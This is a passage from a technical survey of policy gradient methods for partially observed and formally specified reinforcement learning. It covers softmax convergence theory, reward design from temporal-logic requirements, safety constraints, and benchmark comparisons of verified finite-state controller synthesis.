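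In the lamp example, let w range from −1 to 1. Lifting uses w = 1 under the number 1 and w = −1 under the number 2, which gives an upper bound of 80.6% on the chance of success, while the true maximum is 57.5%. With one weight, splitting the interval soon closes this gap. With a network of 10,000 weights, halving each weight's interval once produces 2 to the power of 10,000 boxes.

A small box of weights can also contain very different policies. Suppose an action's score is the weighted sum of 100 hidden units that each output 1, and each weight may vary by 0.05 in either direction. The score can then vary by 5 either way, so an action with probability 0.5 at the centre of the box may have any probability from 0.7% to 99.3% within it. Conversely, very different weights can produce the same policy. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on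 unchanged, multiplying all weights into a unit by 10 and dividing all weights out of it by 10 does not change the network's output.

If the agent has no memory and few enough observations for lifting, an analyst can run the network on each observation, list its action probabilities, and apply lifting to a box around them. The proof then covers every network whose outputs lie in that box, whatever its weights.

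### Memory without nodes

The exact gradient method requires the induced chain to have finitely many states. For a recurrent network, each state of the chain combines a state of the environment with the network's memory, which is a list of real numbers. Hudák and colleagues describe networks whose memory update is a fixed function of the old memory and the current observation. With ten possible observations per step, such a network may reach ten billion different memories after ten steps. Unless many of these memories coincide, there is no finite set of equations to solve. An agent that receives its entire history as input has the same problem.

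Sampling still works because a simulated run visits only one memory state per step. Backpropagation through the whole run gives the derivatives of the actions' log-probabilities. Researchers can also extract a finite-state controller from the trained network and analyse that instead.

Another option is to cut off the history. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, replace a POMDP with an MDP whose states are the last ℓ pairs of actions and observations. They assume filter stability, which means that older events quickly stop mattering for what the agent should believe about the hidden state. Two histories that agree on the last ℓ pairs must lead to beliefs that differ by at most (1 − ρ)^ℓ, for some ρ between 0 and 1. The optimal value of the shortened model then differs from the true optimum by at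 most

2r/(1 − γ)² · (1 − ρ)^ℓ,

where r is the largest reward per step and γ is the discount factor, by which the weight of a reward shrinks with each step of delay.

For r = 1, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, a window of eight pairs brings this bound below 1, compared with a largest possible total reward of 10. If the agent has two actions and two observations, there are 65,536 such windows, which an exact solver can handle. With four actions and ten observations, there are about 6.6 trillion. The assumption also fails for some tasks. For example, an agent that learns a door code at the start and needs it 1,000 steps later must remember it for more than eight steps.

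Huang and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm's total shortfall against the best POMDP policy grows more slowly than the number of policy updates. The neural network is the critic, which estimates each action's value. A fixed formula turns these estimates into action probabilities, so the theorem does not cover using gradient ascent to tune a policy's own weights.

### Softmax near certainty

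Softmax probabilities are never zero, so the search stays within the graph-preserving instantiations without projection, but it also cannot reduce the probability of a dangerous action to zero.

The softmax function also shrinks the gradient. In a fully observed problem with a separate score θ(s, a) for each action in each state, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the derivative as

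∂J/∂θ(s, a) = y(s) · π(a | s) · (Q(s, a) − x(s)).

As before, y(s) is the expected number of visits to s, Q(s, a) is the expected reward after action a, and x(s) is the expected reward from s under the current policy. The new factor is π(a | s), which means that an excellent action's score barely rises if the policy almost never picks it.

If a decision earns 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, the expected reward is p, the probability of choosing the right action. Gradient ascent on p with a learning rate of 0.1 raises it from 0.01 to above 0.5 in five updates. Gradient ascent on a weight w, where p = σ(w), needs about 1,100 updates at the same learning rate, because the derivative starts at p(1 − p) = 0.0099. From p = 0.001 it needs about 10,000. The sigmoid σ is symmetric, so getting from 0.5 to 0.99 also takes about 1,100 updates, and getting from 0.5 to 0.999 takes about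 10,000. An S-shaped function slowed the pMC experiments near the edges of the region in the same way.

### What is proved when the agent sees everything

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that plain softmax gradient ascent converges to the optimal policy when the problem is fully observed and each action in each state has its own score. The theorem assumes exact gradients, a small learning rate and a nonzero probability of starting in every state. Gradient ascent can't get stuck at a local optimum because, if some action in some state beats the current policy, raising its score improves the result without changing the action probabilities in other states. The optimal policy is usually deterministic, so the scores have to grow without limit to approach it.

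Agarwal and colleagues did not give a rate for this convergence. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* showed that the distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1 divided by the number of updates, as in the single-decision example. But the constant of proportionality depends on the smallest probability the policy gives to an optimal action at any time during the search, and that probability can be tiny.

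Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built problems in which this ruins the method. There are at most three actions per state, all start states and all actions are equally likely at first, and the gradients are exact. To bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, with rewards between −1 and 1 per step, the search still needs at least

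(c/η) · S^(2^(c′/(1 − γ)))

updates, where S is the number of states, η the learning rate, and c and c′ are constants. The problem has a chain of key states, each of which takes roughly the 1.5th power of the time that the state two places earlier took. Leaving constants aside, if the first key state takes 1,000 updates, the third takes about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) gives the intuition that the search crawls when the policy's probability of the optimal action is close to zero.

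Agarwal and colleagues also analysed methods that avoid this problem. In the table, A is the number of actions, ε is the permitted distance from the optimum, and D measures how much more often an optimal agent visits a state than starts in it.

| Method, with exact gradients | Updates needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Probabilities as parameters, with projection | D² · S · A / ((1 − γ)⁶ · ε²) |
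| Softmax with a log barrier | D² · S² · A² / ((1 − γ)⁶ · ε²) |
| Softmax with the natural gradient | 1 / ((1 − γ)² · ε) |

The first method is the closest to a pMC search because it changes the probabilities directly and moves them back when they leave the allowed range. In the worst case it is exponentially faster than plain softmax. The log barrier penalizes probabilities near zero. The natural gradient corrects for how strongly each score affects the policy. For a single decision with a separate score per action, it adds a multiple of each action's reward to that action's score, however unlikely the action is. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 100, and the exact bound guarantees a policy within 1 of the optimum after 20,000 updates, regardless of the number of states. Li and colleagues note that the natural gradient underlies PPO, the algorithm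 that Hudák and colleagues use to train their recurrent networks.

In *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (January 2026), Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues replace softmax with a family of functions whose probabilities fall more slowly as scores drop. If one of two actions scores 20 points below the other, softmax gives it a probability of about two in a billion, while one member of the new family gives it about 0.4%. Using these functions and a matching penalty in the objective, they prove that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially, even with noisy gradients. They note that no such guarantee exists for softmax with the usual entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. Their proof still requires a separate score for each state and action.

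### What is proved when scores share weights

Networks violate the condition that each score can change independently of the others. The simplest case is a single decision where each action's score is a weighted sum of its fixed features. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier theorem that even this case can have exponentially many local optima.

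They compare two problems with four actions, worth 9, 8, 7 and 6, and two weights, u and v:

| Action's reward | Score in problem A | Score in problem B |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −2v | −2v |
| 8 | −u | v |
| 7 | v | −u |
| 6 | 2u | 2u |

In problem A, softmax gradient ascent reaches the best action from every starting point. In problem B, it can get stuck on the action worth 8. When v is large, that action has most of the probability, and the best action has a very low score. Reducing v would eventually favour the best action, but it would first shift probability to the actions worth 7 and 6, so the gradient increases v.

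The problems differ in whether any choice of weights ranks the actions in the order of their rewards. In problem A, u = v = −1 does so, with scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. In problem B, ranking the action worth 9 above the one worth 8 requires a negative v, and ranking the action worth 7 above the one worth 6 requires a negative u. The action worth 8 then has a negative score and the action worth 7 a positive one, so no choice of weights gives the right order. The usual measure of a network's quality, how closely its scores can match the true rewards, is nearly the same for both problems (14.23 and 14.32).

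Gradient ascent can fail even when some weights reproduce the rewards exactly. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-action example in which it never reaches the best action from certain starting points. Success also depends on the update rule. The natural gradient solves problem B but fails on a third arrangement of the same features, where the plain gradient succeeds. Both succeed in problem A, but Mei and colleagues ran the natural gradient for 85 updates and the plain one for 8.5 million.

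These results concern a single decision. In *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) write that it is unclear how the ordering conditions apply to MDPs. They make a stronger assumption, that for every policy, a weighted sum of the features can match the values of all actions, up to a constant in each state. They then prove for MDPs that the distance from the optimum shrinks exponentially over time, given an entropy term in the objective, exact gradients and suitable features. Their policies have a single layer of weights over fixed features, whereas a deep network also changes its features during training.

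Agarwal and colleagues bound how far the natural gradient can fall short of the optimal policy for policy classes, including neural ones, that may not contain it. The bound includes a term for how badly the class approximates the action values, and more updates do not remove that term.

### What is proved when the agent cannot see the state

Partial observability has the same effect as shared weights, because states that look alike must use the same probabilities. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) considers the extreme case of a blind agent, which draws its action from the same distribution at every step, and proves that finding the best distribution is NP-hard.

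In their construction, the agent names a node of a graph at each step and is penalized if that node is the same as the last one or directly connected to it. The agent's best policy is to choose evenly among the nodes of the largest set in which no two are directly connected. Finding the size of such a set is a classic hard problem, and a gradient method that quickly found the best policy in every POMDP would also solve it. Accordingly, Galesloot and colleagues claim only that policy gradient ascent converges to a local optimum for a single POMDP with a finite-state controller.

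DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, trace some of these local optima to what the gradient measures. In their example, an agent moves between a left and a right state that it cannot tell apart. The penalty is 2 for changing sides, 1 for staying on the left and 0 for staying on the right. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8 and a 60% chance of starting on the left, the expected total penalty is 1.2 for always going right and 5.4 for always going left, yet a search that starts near "always left" stays there.

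This happens because the gradient measures the effect of changing one action at a time. If an agent on the left goes right once and then returns to its old policy, it incurs the cost of two crossings, and its total cost rises from 5 to 6.8. If it went right four times in a row before returning to that policy, its total cost would fall to about 4.5. But when the probability of going right is close to zero, runs with several such moves are too rare to affect the derivative.

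DeWeese and Qu therefore draw a deterministic policy at random and keep it for k steps before drawing again. They prove that, as k grows, gradient descent on this modified problem comes exponentially close to the best deterministic policy in the class. The method must be free to choose any probability distribution over the deterministic policies, which a network with shared weights does not allow. With 20 observations and two actions, there are already about a million such policies. The best deterministic policy is also a weak benchmark for agents that need to randomize. In the two-room problem, the best one without memory leaves the agent stuck half the time.

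## How can a formal requirement become a training signal when runs can only be sampled?

A policy gradient needs a reward, but designers usually start from a requirement, such as "reach the goal without hitting a bomb, with probability at least 0.99". A model checker with the full model can evaluate such a requirement directly. A program that can only sample runs must instead score each run, and the quantity it maximizes is often not quite the probability the designer intended.

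### From a requirement to a reward

A reachability requirement translates into a reward the same way as for pMCs. A run gets a reward of 1 when it first enters the target and 0 otherwise. The log-derivative estimator then applies as before.

Requirements about the order of events take more work. Researchers often write them in linear temporal logic (LTL). *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes LTL as ordinary logic with extra operators for time. "Next" refers to the following step, "eventually" to some step from now on, and "always" to every step from now on. "A until B" requires B to happen at some point and A to hold at every step before then. For example, "(not bomb) until goal" requires an agent to reach the goal and avoid bombs on the way.

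Whether a run satisfies this formula depends on its past as well as its current state. Software therefore converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that runs alongside the environment and records progress:

1. A labelling function lists the facts that hold in the current state, such as "bomb" or "goal".
2. The automaton starts in the state "waiting". The label "goal" moves it to "accepted", the label "bomb" moves it to "failed", and otherwise it stays where it is.
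3. Once in "accepted" or "failed", it never leaves.
4. The run earns 1 on entering "accepted".

Pairing every environment state with every automaton state gives a product model, in which the requirement is again a reachability problem. This is the same construction as pairing the states of a POMDP with memory nodes. A sampler doesn't have to build the full product, because it only needs to track the automaton's current state during each run.

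The policy often needs the automaton's state as an input. An agent that has to visit A and then B must know whether it has already been to A. The automaton serves as this memory, and the requirement determines how it updates, so the search only has to find the action probabilities. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) does something similar for requirements about total cost. Its policies receive the remaining budget and the time step as inputs, and a run violates the requirement if the budget falls below zero.

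Some requirements never end. For example, a robot in the survey by Manganaris and colleagues has to keep visiting two offices forever, and no finite run can confirm that it will. The automaton for such a requirement accepts a run that passes through accepting states infinitely often. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that even this reduces to reachability if the MDP is known. The first step is to find the states from which some policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1, and the second is to maximize the probability of reaching them. The first step depends only on which transitions are possible, but a program that samples runs can never be sure it has seen every possible transition.

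### When almost every run earns zero

Suppose an agent has to make the right choice ten times in a row and makes each one with probability 0.4. It succeeds in about one run in 10,000, so a batch of 1,000 runs contains no success about 90% of the time. In such a batch, every run has weight zero in the log-derivative estimator, so the estimated gradient is exactly zero and the policy does not change. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because the batch's average reward is also zero and any other constant adds far more noise than information.

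The estimator is still correct on average, because a batch with one success gives a gradient about ten times too large. It takes about 29,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and about 950,000 to reduce the standard error to 10% of the gradient.

The exact method avoids this problem. The derivative of the success probability with respect to each of the ten choice probabilities is 0.4⁹, or about 0.00026. This is small but positive, so a search that uses only the derivative's sign would take a full step on all ten. Raising each probability from 0.4 to 0.5 makes success about nine times as likely.

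Dangers cause the same difficulty as distant goals. If a policy hits a bomb once in 10,000 runs, most batches contain no accident and so give the program no signal to avoid one.

Designers often add smaller rewards for partial progress. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, warn that adding them carelessly can change what the agent learns to do. Without them, rewards can be extremely sparse. In one of their tasks, the automaton has three states with 64 transitions each, and only one transition yields a reward.

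### What discounting does to the ranking

Many reinforcement learning algorithms use a discount factor γ, so a run that first reaches the target after k steps receives a reward of γᵏ instead of 1, as Palasamudram and colleagues point out. Suppose one route reaches the target with probability 0.99 after 100 steps, and another reaches it with probability 0.5 after 10 steps. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward is 0.36 for the first route and 0.45 for the second, so maximizing it selects the second route, even though that route fails half the time.

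Here any γ above 0.9925 gives the right ranking. If the safer route took 10,000 steps, γ would have to exceed 0.99993. No fixed value works in every environment. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a theorem by Alur and colleagues showing that no general translation from reachability to discounted reward preserves optimal policies, or even near-optimal ones.

For runs that end, the simplest answer is not to discount. If the program has to cut runs off after 500 steps, it maximizes the probability of reaching the target within that limit, a requirement a designer can at least read and judge.

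For requirements that never end, where the total reward could grow without limit, Bozkurt and colleagues use two discount factors, β and γ. Each visit to an accepting state gives a reward of 1 − β and multiplies all later rewards by β, while every other step multiplies them by γ. If γ is close enough to 1, a run that keeps returning to accepting states collects a total reward of almost 1. The expected total approaches the probability of satisfying the requirement as both factors approach 1, provided γ approaches 1 faster than β.

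With fixed discount factors, the ranking of policies can still be wrong. Bozkurt and colleagues compare a policy that visits an accepting state at each of the first 1,000 steps and then never again with one that visits an accepting state once every 1,000 steps forever. Only the second satisfies the requirement. With β = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, the first has a return of more than 0.999 and the second about 0.09. With β = 0.9999 and γ a billionth below 1, the returns are about 0.10 and 0.99. Bozkurt and colleagues nevertheless advise starting with a smaller β, because training is more stable, and raising it until training begins to fail.

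### Thresholds as constraints

"At least 0.99" is a constraint on a probability. If it is the only requirement, a program can maximize the probability and stop once it reaches 0.99, as the search for pMCs does. But most agents also have to be fast or cheap, and raising the probability of safety above the threshold may reduce the reward. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) therefore maximizes the expected reward among policies that stay safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

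One could try to fold the constraint into the reward with a fixed weight λ on safety. Suppose a shortcut pays 10 and is safe with probability 0.95, while the normal route pays 8 and is always safe. An agent that takes the shortcut with probability p earns 8 + 2p on average and is safe with probability 1 − 0.05p. A threshold of 0.99 allows p up to 0.2, for an average reward of 8.4. The combined objective is

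8 + 2p + λ · (1 − 0.05p),

which changes with p at the rate 2 − 0.05λ. If λ is below 40, the best choice is p = 1, which is too dangerous. If λ is above 40, the best choice is p = 0, which gives up reward for no reason. At exactly 40, every p is equally good. No fixed weight singles out p = 0.2.

Primal-dual methods adjust the weight λ during training, raising it while the policy is less safe than the threshold and lowering it while the policy is safer. In the example, λ moves back and forth around 40 and p around 0.2. Chen and colleagues prove that their version is nearly optimal and meets the constraint on average, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets it.

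Such methods need the gradient of the probability of staying safe. In 2022, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain presented an explicit formula for it in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, to their knowledge the first. The underlying idea is older. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the log-derivative estimator applies directly if a run scores 1 when all its states are safe and 0 otherwise. In a pMC, the probability of staying safe is 1 minus the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

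Before that, most researchers had limited the expected amount of unsafe behaviour instead. This can be a very different constraint, because if 99% of steps have to be safe on average, every run of 100 steps may include one collision. Chen and colleagues show that for runs of n steps, keeping the average share of safe steps at or above 1 − δ/n guarantees the probabilistic requirement. For n = 100 and δ = 0.01, the share must be at least 99.99%. This rules out some policies that meet the requirement, such as one that enters the unsafe area in only 0.5% of runs but then stays there for ten steps, so that 99.95% of its steps are safe.

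Primal-dual training may pass through many unsafe policies on the way to a safe one. Mestres and colleagues try to keep every intermediate policy close to safe. At each update, they use a local estimate to predict which steps are safe enough, then take the one closest to the ordinary gradient step. The estimate uses the current safety level, its gradient and a penalty for long steps. They prove that, with high probability, the safety violation stays below a limit that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of runs per update.

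For a network with 10,000 weights trained over 1,000 updates, the theorem's formula gives about four billion runs per update to keep the sampling error within 0.01 with 95% confidence over the whole training. It gives this number even if no entry of a single run's gradient estimate exceeds 1 in size. The policies trained for a humanoid robot and a small drone ran on the real machines without further training, but they came from a practical version of the method that does not meet all the theorem's assumptions.

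### Why no number of samples is enough in general

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that for most LTL requirements, a learner without a model cannot guarantee a near-optimal policy after a fixed number of samples. Near-optimal here means that, with confidence 1 − δ, the policy's probability of satisfying the requirement is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ, the requirement and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

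Their argument uses two environments that differ only in the roles of two actions. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, while action 2 leads to a trap in the same way. In the second, the actions are swapped. The best policy reaches the goal with probability 1 in either environment. But until the learner has seen at least one transition to the goal or the trap, it can only guess which action is right. To have a failure probability of at most δ, it needs at least

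ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the learner does not know p, no number fixed in advance is enough. This remains true if it may sample any action in any state.

The same problem affects every LTL formula that cannot be decided within a fixed number of steps. Examples are "eventually reach the goal", "never hit a bomb" and "avoid A until B", so even plain reachability has no such guarantee, although "reach the goal within 100 steps" does. When Yang and colleagues ran published algorithms on the two environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed for a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. The theorem does not apply to a synthesis tool for pMCs, because the tool's model includes p.

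Two years later, in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) identified a large class of objectives that do allow the guarantee. For these objectives, a long enough beginning of a run almost determines its score. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 917 steps adds at most 0.01 to the discounted total. "Eventually reach the goal" is outside this class, because two runs can agree for a million steps and then score 0 and 1. The class does include discounted automaton-based rewards with fixed factors, so a learner can get a guarantee for the discounted score. But without further knowledge of the environment, it cannot tell how far that score is from the true probability.

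Palasamudram and colleagues note that knowing a lower bound on the smallest nonzero transition probability is enough to restore the guarantee. Their algorithm does without this bound by guessing 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and it tightens its accuracy and confidence at the same rate. At each stage, it estimates the transition probabilities from samples and computes a policy for the estimated model. They prove that, with probability 1, all policies from some stage on are exactly optimal. But nobody can tell from the samples whether the algorithm has reached that stage. The algorithm also keeps a table of states and actions, which is infeasible for most neural agents.

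*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives the first near-optimal bounds on the number of samples needed to learn a policy that returns to certain states again and again under a constraint. The bounds assume a simulator that the learner can query in any state. Finding such bounds for the wider class of ω-regular requirements, which includes all of LTL, remains an open problem.

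### Soft labels in a differentiable simulator

The methods so far treat the environment as a black box that returns a reward. A differentiable simulator also computes how the next state changes with the current state and action. A program can then differentiate the reward through the simulated physics, instead of multiplying log-derivatives by a sampled reward. This usually gives a much less noisy gradient, but it requires a reward that changes smoothly. An automaton's output is either 0 or 1, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

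Bozkurt and colleagues smooth the verdict in three steps:

1. They replace each yes-or-no label with a number between 0 and 1. If a label means that some quantity g is positive, its soft value is 1/(1 + exp(−g)).
2. They treat these values as probabilities, so the automaton is no longer in a single state but has a probability for each one. Every step updates these probabilities by a matrix multiplication.
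3. They replace the reward for an accepting state with the same reward times the total probability of the accepting states.

In one of their examples, a car brakes at a constant rate from 10 m/s and has to stop between 10 and 20 metres away, before a strip of grass. At a braking rate of a, it stops after 50/a metres, so any rate from 2.5 to 5 m/s² works. At 2.4 m/s², it stops at 20.8 metres. The ordinary verdict is failure, and braking slightly harder doesn't change it. The soft label for "before the 20-metre line" is 0.30, if g is in metres, and braking harder raises it. At 2 m/s², the car stops at 25 metres, where the soft label is only 0.007 and its slope is almost flat, so smoothing helps most when a run is close to succeeding.

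Soft labels are not real probabilities, and the errors can accumulate. A car one metre short of the grass is not on it, but the soft label for "not on the grass" is 0.73. After ten steps there, the automaton assigns only a 4% probability that the car has never touched the grass. Bozkurt and colleagues note that the logic is correct only if labels are exactly 0 or 1 beyond certain thresholds. Rounding in the computer produces these exact values, but only well away from the boundary.

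They also give a bound on the difference between the soft and the ordinary return. If every g stays at least a distance m from zero, the bound is

1 / (1 + (1 − β)/(1 − h)ᵏ),

where h is the soft value at distance m and k is the number of propositions in the formula. With one proposition, m = 5 and β = 0.99, it is 0.40. Raising β to 0.9999, which brings the ordinary return closer to the true satisfaction probability, loosens the bound to 0.985.

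With more than one proposition, the bound does not hold in general. The proof assumes the worst case is misjudging all propositions at once, but for a requirement such as "always a and b", misjudging one is enough. For m = 5 and β = 0.99, the formula gives a bound of less than 0.005. But a run that satisfies the requirement throughout has an ordinary return of 1 and a soft return of at most 0.75, so the actual difference is at least 0.25.

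The method nevertheless trains well. Bozkurt and colleagues tested it on a cart with a pole and on three simulated legged robots, which had to stay upright, speed up and then stop. In the cart task, two algorithms that use the simulator's derivatives reached returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps. Two standard algorithms that don't use them did much worse, and one of them, SAC, earned no meaningful reward in any of its five trials after 100 million steps. The derivative-based algorithms' performance collapsed when they were given the ordinary rewards instead, so the soft labels were essential. However, Bozkurt and colleagues reported soft returns as a proxy for satisfaction probabilities, which they did not measure directly.

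The approach needs a simulator with useful derivatives and labels that depend on continuous quantities. Bozkurt and colleagues say it does not extend easily to environments with inherently discrete states, and most pMCs describe such environments.

*Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (Matheu, Damera and colleagues, 2026) shows that smoothing can even push an optimizer in the wrong direction. The paper's logic has a third verdict, "unknown", for tasks still in progress. If false, unknown and true are −1, 0 and 1, a natural polynomial for "x and unknown" is (x − x²)/2. It is correct at all three values but peaks at x = 0.5, so an optimizer that maximizes it would stop halfway between unknown and true.

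Matheu and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to each basic condition and computing the probability that the whole formula is true. This probability is smooth, and the original verdict can still be used to check actual runs. But the probability reflects the noise they added rather than chance in the environment. Their method also assumes known, deterministic dynamics and optimizes a sequence of control inputs for a robot arm rather than a stochastic policy.

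### An automaton inside the loss function

*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies a soft automaton to discrete data. It trains transformers, the type of network behind language models, on recorded runs, so it needs no simulator. The network learns to continue a sequence of states, actions and rewards piece by piece. The requirements are written in LTLf, a version of LTL for runs that end, so an ordinary finite automaton can check whether a run meets each one.

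During training, the network generates complete runs of its own. Drawing a definite symbol at each step would block the gradient, so the program uses the Gumbel-Softmax method, which adds random noise to the network's scores and applies a sharp softmax. The result is almost a definite choice but still differentiable. A matrix version of the automaton then computes how far each generated run satisfies the requirement. If P is the average over these runs, the program minimizes

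α · (−log P) + (1 − α) · (prediction error on the recorded runs).

Taking the logarithm of P counteracts the sparse signal because it divides the gradient of P by P, so a small P no longer means a small gradient.

However, P is the probability that runs generated by the network satisfy the requirement, which may differ from the probability in the real environment. If the network generates states as well as actions, training can reduce the loss either by making the agent choose safer actions or by making the network predict that dangerous actions turn out well. Only the second term of the loss, which ties the predictions to recorded data, discourages such predictions.

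Ansarifard and colleagues therefore tested the trained agents in the environment itself, a grid with bombs and goals, and judged the runs with the ordinary automaton. The table compares training without the logic term to training with the best value of α. Each result averages three training runs.

| Network | Requirement | Met without logic term | Met with logic term | Bomb hits without | Bomb hits with |
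|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | Never hit a bomb | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Decision Transformer | Also reach a goal | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Trajectory Transformer | Never hit a bomb | 35.3% | 49.9% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
| Trajectory Transformer | Also reach a goal | 1.8% | 4.7% | 64.7% | 65.0% |

The Decision Transformer's perfect scores depend on a narrow choice of α. At values up to 0.4, the logic term changed nothing. At 0.6, the agent avoided all bombs but never reached a goal, and it did both only at 0.8. The agents always took the most probable action, so a small change in the network's probabilities can switch the whole path from failure to success, which may explain why the results are all or nothing. Ansarifard and colleagues have no explanation yet for the much smaller gains of the Trajectory Transformer, which still failed the harder requirement in more than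 95% of runs.

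## Do exact gradients or trained networks give better verified controllers?

Two recent methods search for finite-state controllers and compute their performance exactly with a model checker. RFPG (2025) tunes a controller's probabilities by following exact gradients. Lexpop (2026) trains a recurrent network on simulated runs and then compresses it into a controller. In the one direct comparison, RFPG did better on models with a few hundred states, while Lexpop did better, sometimes much better, on models with thousands of states or more.

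### One controller for many environments

The comparison uses hidden-model POMDPs, which Galesloot and colleagues introduced together with RFPG. A hidden-model POMDP is a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transition probabilities or rewards. One of them is the real environment for the whole run, but the agent does not know which. The aim is to find a single controller with the best possible worst-case performance across the set.

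Optimizing the average over the environments can give a different controller than optimizing the worst case. Suppose there are three possible environments, each with a single room, and the exit is on the left in two of them and on the right in the third. A memoryless agent that goes left with probability p has the lowest average number of steps at p = 0.59, but it then needs 2.4 steps on average in the third environment. At p = 0.5, it needs an average of 2 steps in each of the three.

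RFPG works as follows:

1. Run an existing solver, SAYNT, for a short time on a few of the environments, and note how much memory its controllers use for each observation. This fixes the size of the new controller.
2. Give the controller random softmax scores for its actions and memory updates.
3. Find the environment in which the current controller does worst.
4. Build the pMC for that environment and take ten gradient steps, using exact derivatives and momentum.
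5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until time runs out, then return the controller with the best worst-case value found so far.

Step 3 is difficult because the set of environments can be huge. The largest in the experiments has about 131,000 members, and model-checking each one after every ten updates would take too long. RFPG therefore uses PAYNT, a synthesis tool that can evaluate many environments at once. Where the environments differ, an imaginary adversary chooses which environment's version of a transition applies. The adversary may choose differently in different states, so the lowest reward it can force is a lower bound on the reward in every environment in the set. If all its choices fit a single environment, that environment is the worst one. Otherwise, PAYNT can split the set and bound each part separately. Parameter lifting uses the same simplification for continuous ranges of parameters.

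### RFPG against four baselines

Two of the baselines use SAYNT, which Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2023) presented in *Search and Explore*. SAYNT alternates between searching over beliefs and searching over controllers. A belief is the set of probabilities the agent should assign to the hidden states given what has happened so far. In the two-room problem, the agent starts with a belief of 50% for each room, and after trying to go left and failing, it can be certain that it is in room 2. In the belief search, Storm computes the best action for each belief within a limited number of steps and assumes that the agent follows a fixed controller after that. In the controller search, PAYNT looks through deterministic finite-state controllers with more and more memory.

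PAYNT's controllers give Storm better estimates of what happens beyond the limit of its search, and PAYNT uses the actions Storm picks to decide which controllers to try first. On one synthetic model, with 15 minutes of computing time, Storm alone found a controller that needs 18,870 steps on average, and PAYNT alone found one that needs 8,223. Together they found the optimal controller, which needs 4,805.

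Galesloot and colleagues could not run the baselines on the full sets of environments, so they drew ten at random from each set. The "separate" baselines compute one controller for each of the ten, using either SAYNT or ordinary gradient ascent, and keep the controller with the best worst-case performance. The "union" baselines combine the ten into one large POMDP that starts in a random environment, so they optimize average performance. Every method had one hour, and the results are averages over ten repetitions.

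The table shows how each controller did in the worst environment of the full set, relative to RFPG trained on the full set. A value below 1 means the controller did worse.

| Model | Environments | States | SAYNT, separate | SAYNT, union | Gradient, separate | Gradient, union | RFPG on the same ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 81 | 299 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
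| Network | 140 | 4,000 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 13,000 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | 6,000 | 86 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles, 8 × 8 grid | 12,000 | 380 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Power manager | 131,000 | 737 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The last column gives the fairest comparison, because RFPG had only the same ten environments as the baselines. It beat them on five of the six models, but its lead was clearly larger than the variation between repetitions only on the power manager. RFPG usually did better still with the full set of environments. But on "avoid", where the agent has to evade patrols, it did better with ten environments than with all 1,600, although the results varied widely.

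Controllers tuned to a single environment can fail badly in others. In one run on the 8 × 8 grid, gradient ascent produced a controller that scored −24 in the environment it was tuned to, −232 in the worst of the ten environments and −431 in the worst of all 12,000. RFPG's controller scored −206 in the worst of all 12,000.

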